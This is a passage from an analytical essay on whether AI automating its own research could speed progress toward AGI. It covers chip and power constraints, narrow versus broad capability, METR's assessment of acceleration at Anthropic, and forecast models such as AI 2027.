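| 2-fold | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

If a laboratory doubled its pace of software progress while its training compute only doubled each year, its effective compute could grow at almost the same rate as before. Outside observers could therefore miss a modest speed-up, though a fivefold one would be obvious in every row of the table. Slower growth in training compute would offset less of the speed-up if efficiency rises tenfold a year, the highest estimate for all stages of training. It would offset more if many algorithmic gains appear only as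 training runs grow, and the need for chips to run experiments increases the offset further.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth. The supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, less than the long-run rate for training compute. Leading runs can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of the chips or using them for longer, and both have limits. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Emberson and Edelman, who expect leading training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

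Money is another constraint. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, three more years of 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute would require 32 times the spending on each training run. AI companies already invest a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, according to Chan and colleagues.

New chips also need memory, a data centre and electricity, and a shortage of any of them leaves the others idle. If a company doubles its chips but can power only half of the new ones, its compute rises by 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible future limits on compute.

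### Three hardware loops

AI could help relieve these shortages. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two feedback loops through hardware. In one, AI improves chip technology by doing the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines for making them. In the other, AI and robots produce more chips. This second loop has a fast part and a much slower part, because a company can get more out of an existing factory much sooner than it can build a new one.

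Automated research could help most with chip design, which is largely done on computers. Chip designers already use better chips to run better design tools. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Extra research on chips has made computing much cheaper. For graphics chips, r is about 5, which means that doubling cumulative research makes computing 32 times as cheap, though Forethought warns that this value of r may be somewhat too high. But r doesn't measure how long the research takes. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a 32-fold gain would take ten years. AI researchers might do the thinking in a few months, but each new generation of chips also needs new manufacturing equipment and test production, and engineers often learn from one generation how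 to make the next. If design took up half of a two-year cycle, instant design would only shorten the cycle to one year.

Existing factories offer quicker but smaller gains. AI could find the causes of defects, keep machines running and schedule production better. These gains run out as the factory approaches its capacity. If 80 per cent of its chips work, eliminating every defect raises the output of working chips by a quarter. A chipmaker could also switch production from other chips to AI chips if customers would pay enough to justify it. Similar software could help data centres get more computing from the electricity they have.

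New factories and power plants would benefit least from automated research. AI can speed up the planning, but builders still have to pour foundations, install machines and connect the site to the grid. If planning takes one year of a four-year project, automating it saves at most a year. Capable robots could shorten construction, but someone would have to build them first. Chan and colleagues note that hardware gains typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. They add that physical experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation could slow even superhuman AI.

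A software explosion that lasted less than two years would therefore run mostly on chips that already existed or were on order when it began. The slower loops matter more if software falls just short of sustaining an acceleration by itself. In Ord's paper, AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, so new chips add AI labour just as better software does. In the earlier example with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency on a fixed stock of chips takes 7 per cent longer than the last. A company could prevent this slowdown by doubling its chips for every four doublings of efficiency, or every two years if efficiency doubles every six months.

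If the company's chips instead grew 3.3-fold a year, like the recent world supply, efficiency gains in this example would gradually speed up from two doublings a year towards almost seven. The example ignores limits on parallel work and on how far software can improve. The acceleration would last only while chip factories and the power supply kept growing fast enough.

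## Whether faster AI research produces general ability

A laboratory with plenty of chips could speed up its research enormously and still not build AGI. The feedback loop only requires AI to be good at AI research, but AGI would also have to do other kinds of cognitive work, which make up most of the total.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which an AI system needs to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful across the economy. Better algorithms may raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. This feedback loop runs just as fast even if each new model is much better at making training runs cheaper but hardly better at negotiating a contract.

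### When only narrow capability accelerates

The condition for a self-sustaining loop is the same as before, with narrow capability in place of capability in general. Broad capability accelerates too only if the gain it gets from each doubling of efficiency does not shrink too quickly. Cunningham and colleagues express this with a "superelasticity", the percentage by which the effect of algorithms on broad capability changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent:

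(sum for the narrow loop) + superelasticity > 1

In the earlier example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 add up to 1.1, so broad progress accelerates only if the superelasticity is above −0.1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 7 per cent less time than the last, so the broad gain from each doubling must shrink by less than 7 per cent. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and adds 4.5 points of broad capability, on a scale like the ECI. The ten doublings take 3.7 years in every row.

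| Fall in the broad gain with each doubling | Broad gain over ten doublings | Speed of broad progress in the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 points | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 36 points | 1.2 times |
| 7% | 34 points | the same |
| 10% | 29 points | 0.7 times |
| 20% | 20 points | 0.25 times |

In the last row, efficiency doubles almost twice as fast by the end, while broad progress has slowed to a quarter of its original speed. Broad capability could never rise by more than 22.5 points, however much the algorithms improved.

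Nobody has measured the superelasticity for economically useful work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is close to zero for the ECI, because scores have risen by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training compute over many orders of magnitude. That would correspond to the first row, but benchmarks leave out a lot of messy work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled is also limited, because it covers only "well-specified tasks", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026).

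Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though they admit that dividing the two so cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. It might also bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while messier fields moved slowly.

### Data from outside the laboratory

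Gains in general ability might be smaller because the necessary data lies outside the laboratory. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that AI research needs experiment compute and real-world data as well as cognitive effort. Erdil expects that if a company increased cognitive effort by many orders of magnitude but left the other inputs mostly unchanged, the acceleration would fizzle out.

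He also thinks people underrate how hard it is to automate a researcher's job. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks are not reasoning tasks. These tasks depend on acting independently, handling images and other media, and staying coherent over long projects, so an AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs.

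If research requires nearly all the abilities that other jobs do, AI cannot get far ahead in research alone, and a laboratory that had fully automated its research would already be close to AGI. If research requires much less, it can accelerate early while AI's other skills lag behind. Either possibility could delay AGI, but they conflict, so a sceptic cannot rely fully on both.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect data to hold back self-improvement. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that collecting data is a social process and that some capabilities may require interaction with the real world. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can search the web and use tools. It could find any web page and run any code it needed, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. They still want early warning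 systems for self-improvement in case they are wrong.

These arguments are about what AI might need, and neither essay measures how much real-world data general ability requires. Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong". He sees about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, algorithmic progress will be ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute at most doubles.

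### Learning from less data

Automated researchers could look for ways to make AI learn from as few examples as people do. Suppose a model needs 100,000 examples of a task that takes an expert an hour. One expert working 40 hours a week would take 48 years to produce them. If a new method made learning 100 times as efficient, the expert would need 25 weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how narrow progress could quickly become broad by accident. An AI system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very little data and update the model while people are using it.

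AI could also build simulated workplaces for other models to practise in. Developers are only beginning to learn how to make good training environments, so these may improve a lot. But a model can learn from a simulation only what its builder knew to include, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reproduce the complexity of real work convincingly enough. A model would have to be deployed to learn what the simulation leaves out, using new data from customers' corrections and complaints.

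Narrow research agents may be bad at finding new ways to learn, which would weaken this reply. Cunningham and colleagues think agents might make steady progress on benchmarks but remain less effective at major breakthroughs of this kind. Narayanan adds that researchers who use similar AI models tend to end up with similar ideas. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says it is unknown whether automated research will merely speed up the present kind of AI or change what AI is. If it only speeds up the present kind, the shortage of real-world data matters much more.

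### Booking travel and running medical trials

Booking a trip is a useful test because it seems trivial to people, yet Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful AI agent for it. Part of the skill is operating websites, which a laboratory can train an agent to do on copies of booking sites, using a program to check the names, dates and prices.

The agent must also judge whether a particular traveller would pay £40 more to avoid a 6 a.m. departure, or whether a connection is too short for someone in a wheelchair. Developers can learn what individual travellers want from the bookings they change or cancel, but not from more research inside the laboratory. Suppose one booking in 100 goes wrong and a new version halves that rate. A trial would need about 4,700 bookings with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A service that handles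 100,000 bookings a day would make them in under three hours, although some mistakes would be discovered only when people travelled weeks later. The need for real-world data therefore seems likely to delay this skill by weeks or months, provided customers are willing to use the agent while it still makes mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could not do a medical researcher's job, whatever its abilities, because society should not and will not let AI systems run large experiments on people. Better algorithms also cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

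Human researchers also have to wait for clinical trials, however. An AI that chose hypotheses, designed trials and interpreted results as well as a good researcher would have the researcher's abilities, even if regulation and biology limited how fast it made progress. The example is therefore strong evidence that AI would not make medicine advance as fast as software, but much weaker evidence that AI could not learn to do medical research.

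A model could try to learn how to run clinical trials by reading every published one, but papers rarely explain why a hospital struggled to recruit patients or why a nurse distrusted a measurement. People learn these things over years of work. An AI assisting with hundreds of trials at once might see as many such problems in a year as a researcher does in a career, but only if hospitals let it take part.

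### Whether wide deployment must come first

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think AI will have to spread through the economy before progress can accelerate sharply. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, they predict AGI in 2045 or later and reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, but expect explosive economic growth. They co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

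Erdil argues that simulated researchers in a single data centre cannot supply the extra compute and data, but a world economy largely automated by AI could build far more chips and generate far more data. This acceleration would start only after AI had automated much of the economy, so it could not be what makes that automation happen soon.

Deployment may not have to be that wide to help, because a single company's revenue already pays for more data and chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the research loop and these economic loops add up to more than 1. Their calibration implies a strength of about 0.56 for the research loop, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.44. If researchers' labour has a weight of one third, the research loop's strength is only 0.2, and the economic loops would have to contribute more than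 0.8.

Nobody has estimated the economic loops well enough to know whether they are that strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies' revenue can still grow quickly, because investors and a minority of heavy users can pay for a lot of chips, but data from ordinary workplaces would take longer to arrive.

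### What counts as AGI

If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, faster software research could in principle supply most of what is missing. That definition doesn't require robots or widespread use. The main doubt is whether AI could learn the parts of each job that are harder to measure.

Erdil forecasts something more demanding, the full automation of remote work. In April 2025 his median estimate was about 20 years away, with a 30 per cent chance within ten. His definition requires AI to actually do the work, not just be capable of it, and that takes chips. He estimates that all of NVIDIA's data centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform 4 × 10^21 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^15, that equals about 4 million brains. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips has recently, it would equal roughly 40 million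 brains by the end of 2026.

Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, at least initially. He argues that AI's advantage shrinks on tasks that people do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research. If he is right, 40 million brains' worth of chips would be easily enough to show that AI could do any remote job, but far too few to do all remote jobs. AGI could then arrive years later under one definition than under the other, even if everyone agreed on what the models could do.

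Definitions that cover all occupations are harder to meet. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to figures Erdil cites, jobs that people can do from home account for 46 per cent of American wages. AI that did all of those jobs would fall slightly short of "most" work, measured by wages.

The remaining jobs require a physical presence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. If learning this took 100,000 ten-minute attempts, one robot would need 1.9 years. Using 100 robots, or a learning method 100 times as efficient, would cut that to a week. Better software can reduce the physical practice a robot needs, but companies would still have to build enough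 robots to do the work and train them for many other tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to OpenAI's definition for another reason. They argue that laboratory tests can't establish whether AI outperforms people at their jobs, because that depends on how employers and governments choose to use it. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well, while people keep the essential tasks in between, which are hard to formalise. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he accepts that recursive self-improvement could upset his framework, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

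One forecaster can also give different dates for different definitions. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett gives a median of 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, for AI that could raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. His median for the growth itself is about 20 years or slightly more, because he is only 70 to 80 per cent sure that the capability would produce it.

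## Acceleration measured inside the laboratories

AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up their research, and outsiders usually see only what they choose to publish. The fullest outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Most of them concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

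### Access and redactions

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it could not test them.

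Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and its findings did depend on what Anthropic removed, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full.

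That reason is plausible, but readers still cannot judge how strong the missing evidence was. METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. That judgement is more credible because METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

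### How METR fitted the trend

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it could use the date most employees got access instead of a release date. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way the index turns test results into a scale. A benchmark shows how many tasks a model solved, but not how much better the model had to become to solve them. Suppose a new model solves 20 more tasks out of 100 than the previous one. A small improvement may have been enough if those tasks are all about equally hard, but the improvement must have been much larger if they range from fairly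 hard to extremely hard.

METR therefore repeated the calculation with other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. The results ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This makes the benchmark evidence considerably weaker than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests.

METR's overall conclusion has a separate range. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as between 1.3 and 3, and thezvi calls it a confidence interval. But METR attached no probability to the range. It said, in a passage thezvi also quotes, that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This is the team's judgement after seeing all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted.

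### A lasting change or a single jump

A year of fast progress may be due to one unusually good idea. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year and a new method brings another 9 points at once. It gains 19 points that year, just like a company whose normal pace has risen to 19 points a year. The next year, the company with the new method goes back to gaining 10.

thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the story of a jump, with a step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old pace. The unreleased models are what made METR think a lasting change more likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. If scores keep rising steeply after a jump, the jump cannot be the whole explanation. Still, three models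 from about four months are very few points for a trend, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

The baseline matters just as much, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 13 points a year and temporary problems held it to 10, a gain of 19 would be about 1.5 times the normal pace.

The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which models improve fastest, so progress in AI research as a whole may have accelerated less. But the estimate could also be too low. One reason METR gives, in a list of limitations that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, is that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

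### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may have kept growing quickly, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration in scores. Other explanations remain possible, such as more staff, more compute for experiments or better data.

The people METR interviewed explained the speed-up differently. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

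METR judged that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, and without AI it would be about 1.2 times. The size of the acceleration is more uncertain than AI's share of it. At an 80 per cent share, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.24 times the old one if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and to 2.6 times if it is 3 times as fast.

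The 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The economists Imas and Garicano disagree with METR about the share because they attribute much of the change to higher spending and other inputs. The finding on training compute does not refute them, since a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and data. METR's view deserves more weight because it saw Anthropic's headcounts and internal compute figures, but it hasn't been able to show how those figures rule out the alternatives.

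AI has mostly helped researchers rather than replaced them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", implying that such contributions could come soon. If METR is right, progress doubled well before the full automation that most models of a software intelligence explosion start from.

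METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is the only evidence from inside a laboratory on whether a shortage of experiment compute is slowing its work, and it is weak. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, it is not confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

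### What a doubling requires of researchers

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. Their estimate had been about six times a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, and four times in the April survey on Mythos Preview. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

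METR had been just as critical of an earlier staff survey, which appeared in Anthropic's February risk report. Its review (METR, 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

The gap between 12 and 2 does not by itself mean that the polls and the benchmark trend conflict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must become more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

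If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in the search for better algorithms, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, then making progress 2 to 3 times faster with the same compute requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up ideas faster, so the labour uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra settles on an uplift of roughly 10 times and notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report.

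The table reverses the calculation to show the acceleration that each of three estimates of the uplift at Anthropic would produce. All three cases assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The lower figure in each range assumes that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year before AI helped, and the higher figure assumes that it rose tenfold a year.

| Uplift | Acceleration if labour has half the weight | If labour has a third of the weight |
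|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Kwa, second quarter) | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 (staff survey, April) | 1.4–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 |
| 12 (staff polls, October) | 2.0–2.5 | 1.5–1.8 |

The table leaves out the faster depletion of ideas, which would lower every figure. A doubling would therefore require about a twelvefold uplift, as Cotra says, or more if labour has a third of the weight. The agreement with Cotra is not strong confirmation, because the method turns a wide range of uplifts into fairly similar accelerations.

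Estimates of uplift conflict. Kwa inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from the growth of Anthropic's merged code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. These estimates rose much more slowly than those in the polls at Anthropic, although METR surveyed a different group with access to different models.

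Better models can explain part of the gap. If Kwa is right about the second quarter and the polls are accurate in showing that the uplift has since doubled, the uplift is now about 5. With equal weights, progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as without AI. This seems a reasonable way to combine the evidence, and the result is within METR's range but below its central estimate.

### Anthropic's own estimates

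In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had judged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and Brinsa describes how the two differed. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

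"Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe an estimate just below 2, but most readers would probably have imagined a smaller one. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

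Anthropic's next estimates were lower than 1.97. According to thezvi, the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and did not claim a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's estimate of the same trend is higher, at 1.9, because it includes a few newer unreleased models.

Differences of this size matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for developing models, has a threshold at a twofold acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks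 METR's findings show that it already has.

Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because the two baselines differ. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average for a sustained period, a doubling on METR's baseline would fall short of the threshold. However, an acceleration that the company only expects also counts under the policy, and METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

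McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood relative to the policy.

### The share of research that Claude leads

By Anthropic's own index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in thezvi, includes the 26 per cent figure in a list of criticisms of the company.

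This index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. Claude does help with the rest, so the gain in labour could be much larger. It could also be smaller if supervising Claude takes nearly as long as doing the work.

The rise in the index also does not contradict METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone. Claude can lead a quarter of the work under supervision while people do the parts that determine whether a training run succeeds. The increase in Claude's share from 1 to 26 per cent in six months does not show that research became 26 times as fast, or that the remaining work will be equally easy to hand over.

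### OpenAI and the public record

No outside organisation has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI. The company announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

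In Naam's interpretation, the real research tasks that AI does at OpenAI have not been getting longer. That seems to conflict with the company's announcement, since a system that has learned to do longer tasks should end up doing them. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff still give their agents mostly short tasks, even though the agents can handle longer ones. Naam's interpretation conflicts less with METR's findings, because those are about a different company and because research can speed up when AI does more short tasks. But it is evidence against the view that agents at OpenAI are quickly taking over whole projects. So is Naam's finding that experiments per researcher rose far less than token use.

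Epoch AI's public index provides a test for the whole industry. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later update put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress at the public frontier therefore accelerated in 2024, but there is no sign that the pace has doubled again since October 2025.

Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, so AI assistance is unlikely to explain the change in 2024. An index can apparently nearly double its pace for other reasons, so AI assistance may not be the cause of Anthropic's doubling either. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so METR is not just measuring the same change again.

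The steady public trend and the doubling at Anthropic can both be real. Epoch AI follows the best public model from any developer, while METR followed one company and included models that the public has never used. A company can also speed up by catching up with the frontier. If it starts 8 points behind and draws level within a year while the frontier rises by 14 points, it gains 22 points, about 1.6 times the frontier's gain. However, the public data do not support the claim that the industry as a whole has doubled its pace.

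Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research abilities are also getting harder to measure, so evidence from inside the companies matters more. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement from October, separate from the assessment of Anthropic's own acceleration, under which six METR employees work with the company's internal tools and systems. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture, a much narrower list than the one it applied to the assessment.

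## How the assumption moves dates in scenario forecasts

To put a date on AGI, a forecaster has to turn a view of the feedback loop into years. Suppose AGI is 8 years away at today's pace and AI takes over all AI research in year 3, when five years of work remain. If progress then goes m times as fast as today, AGI arrives after:

3 + 5/m years

If progress runs at 1.5 times today's pace after AI takes over research, AGI is 6.3 years away. At 5 times today's pace it is 4 years away, and at 20 times it is 3.25. Above a multiplier of about 5, the date of automation matters more than the multiplier, because even infinitely fast progress would save only one more year. At a multiplier of 5, AGI would arrive 1.6 years later if AI took over research in year 5 instead of year 3.

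The multiplier matters more if AGI is further away to begin with. The table shows how many years remain until AGI if AI takes over research in year 3.

| Pace after automation | AGI 8 years away at today's pace | AGI 30 years away at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 8 | 30 |
| 1.5 times | 6.3 | 21 |
| 5 times | 4 | 8.4 |
| 20 times | 3.25 | 4.4 |

Two forecasters who disagree by 22 years about how long AGI would take without a speed-up would give dates about a year apart if both expected a 20-fold speed-up. If both expected a 1.5-fold speed-up, their dates would be almost 15 years apart.

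The formula leaves out any help from AI before AI takes over the research. If AI assistance made research 1.5 times as fast from now on, the first three years of work would take two. With a multiplier of 5 after that, AGI would arrive in year 3 instead of year 4.

### Progress multipliers in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later noted that they had considered 2027 the most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

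The forecasters derived the scenario's dates after full coding automation from a series of milestones. According to the AI Futures Project, they first estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone, meaning how many times faster research would go with AI of that ability. A simulation moved through the milestones in order, gradually raising the multiplier.

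For example, suppose human researchers would need four years to cross one of these gaps, and the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal step of work. If it rises from 5 to 25, crossing the gap takes 4.8 months. If it rises from 2 to 4, crossing takes 17 months. The human-only times and the multipliers were largely judgements, so the scenario's pace after full coding automation was largely a judgement too.

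A separate model estimated when the first milestone, the "superhuman coder", would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With median inputs, the model gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed growth in METR's time horizons. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his personal median at 2030 because he distrusted the model.

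### Three stages to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model, which the group published in December 2025, divides the path into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the task length the forecasters think such an AI could handle, and calculates how much effective compute reaching that length would take. The feedback assumption affects this stage because AI that helps with coding makes effective compute grow faster.

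In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. How long this takes depends on how good its taste already is, how fast it improves and how much automated coding helps when experiment compute is scarce.

By the third stage AI does all the research, and the time to superintelligence depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This stage takes months in some simulations, but in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence isn't reached until more chips are available.

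The model's closest milestone to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more demanding than AGI as defined here. The AI Futures Project says the model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so it offers little evidence on whether a narrow acceleration would become a broad one.

The new model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, 3.25 years later than one version of the old model did and five years later than the other. The table breaks down the five-year difference.

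| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-ups from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first two changes weaken the feedback loop, so about three of the five years came from assumptions about feedback. The forecasters had mainly corrected their model, having learned little new about what AI could do. The earlier version had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from partly automated research.

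Ignoring diminishing returns can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose a company keeps hiring enough people to double efficiency every six months, and a milestone is 12 doublings away. AI then permanently doubles the company's research effort. In the old model, which ignores diminishing returns, progress would stay twice as fast and the milestone would arrive in three years instead of six. If β is 0.5, the pace doubles at first but falls back toward the old rate as the company uses up easy ideas sooner. The company never gets more than two doublings, or one year, ahead of its old path, so the milestone arrives after slightly more than five years.

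Lifland also adjusted the new model's output. He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. But he made the later stages faster, raising from 43 to 60 per cent the probability that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years. His main reasons were that AI would also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and that laboratories could shift to research that needs less compute.

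### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, METR published an alternative to the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters instead of 33. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99 per cent of AI research, and its median date is in 2032. It starts from the Jones equation:

new ideas per year = (human labour / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ × A^(1−β)

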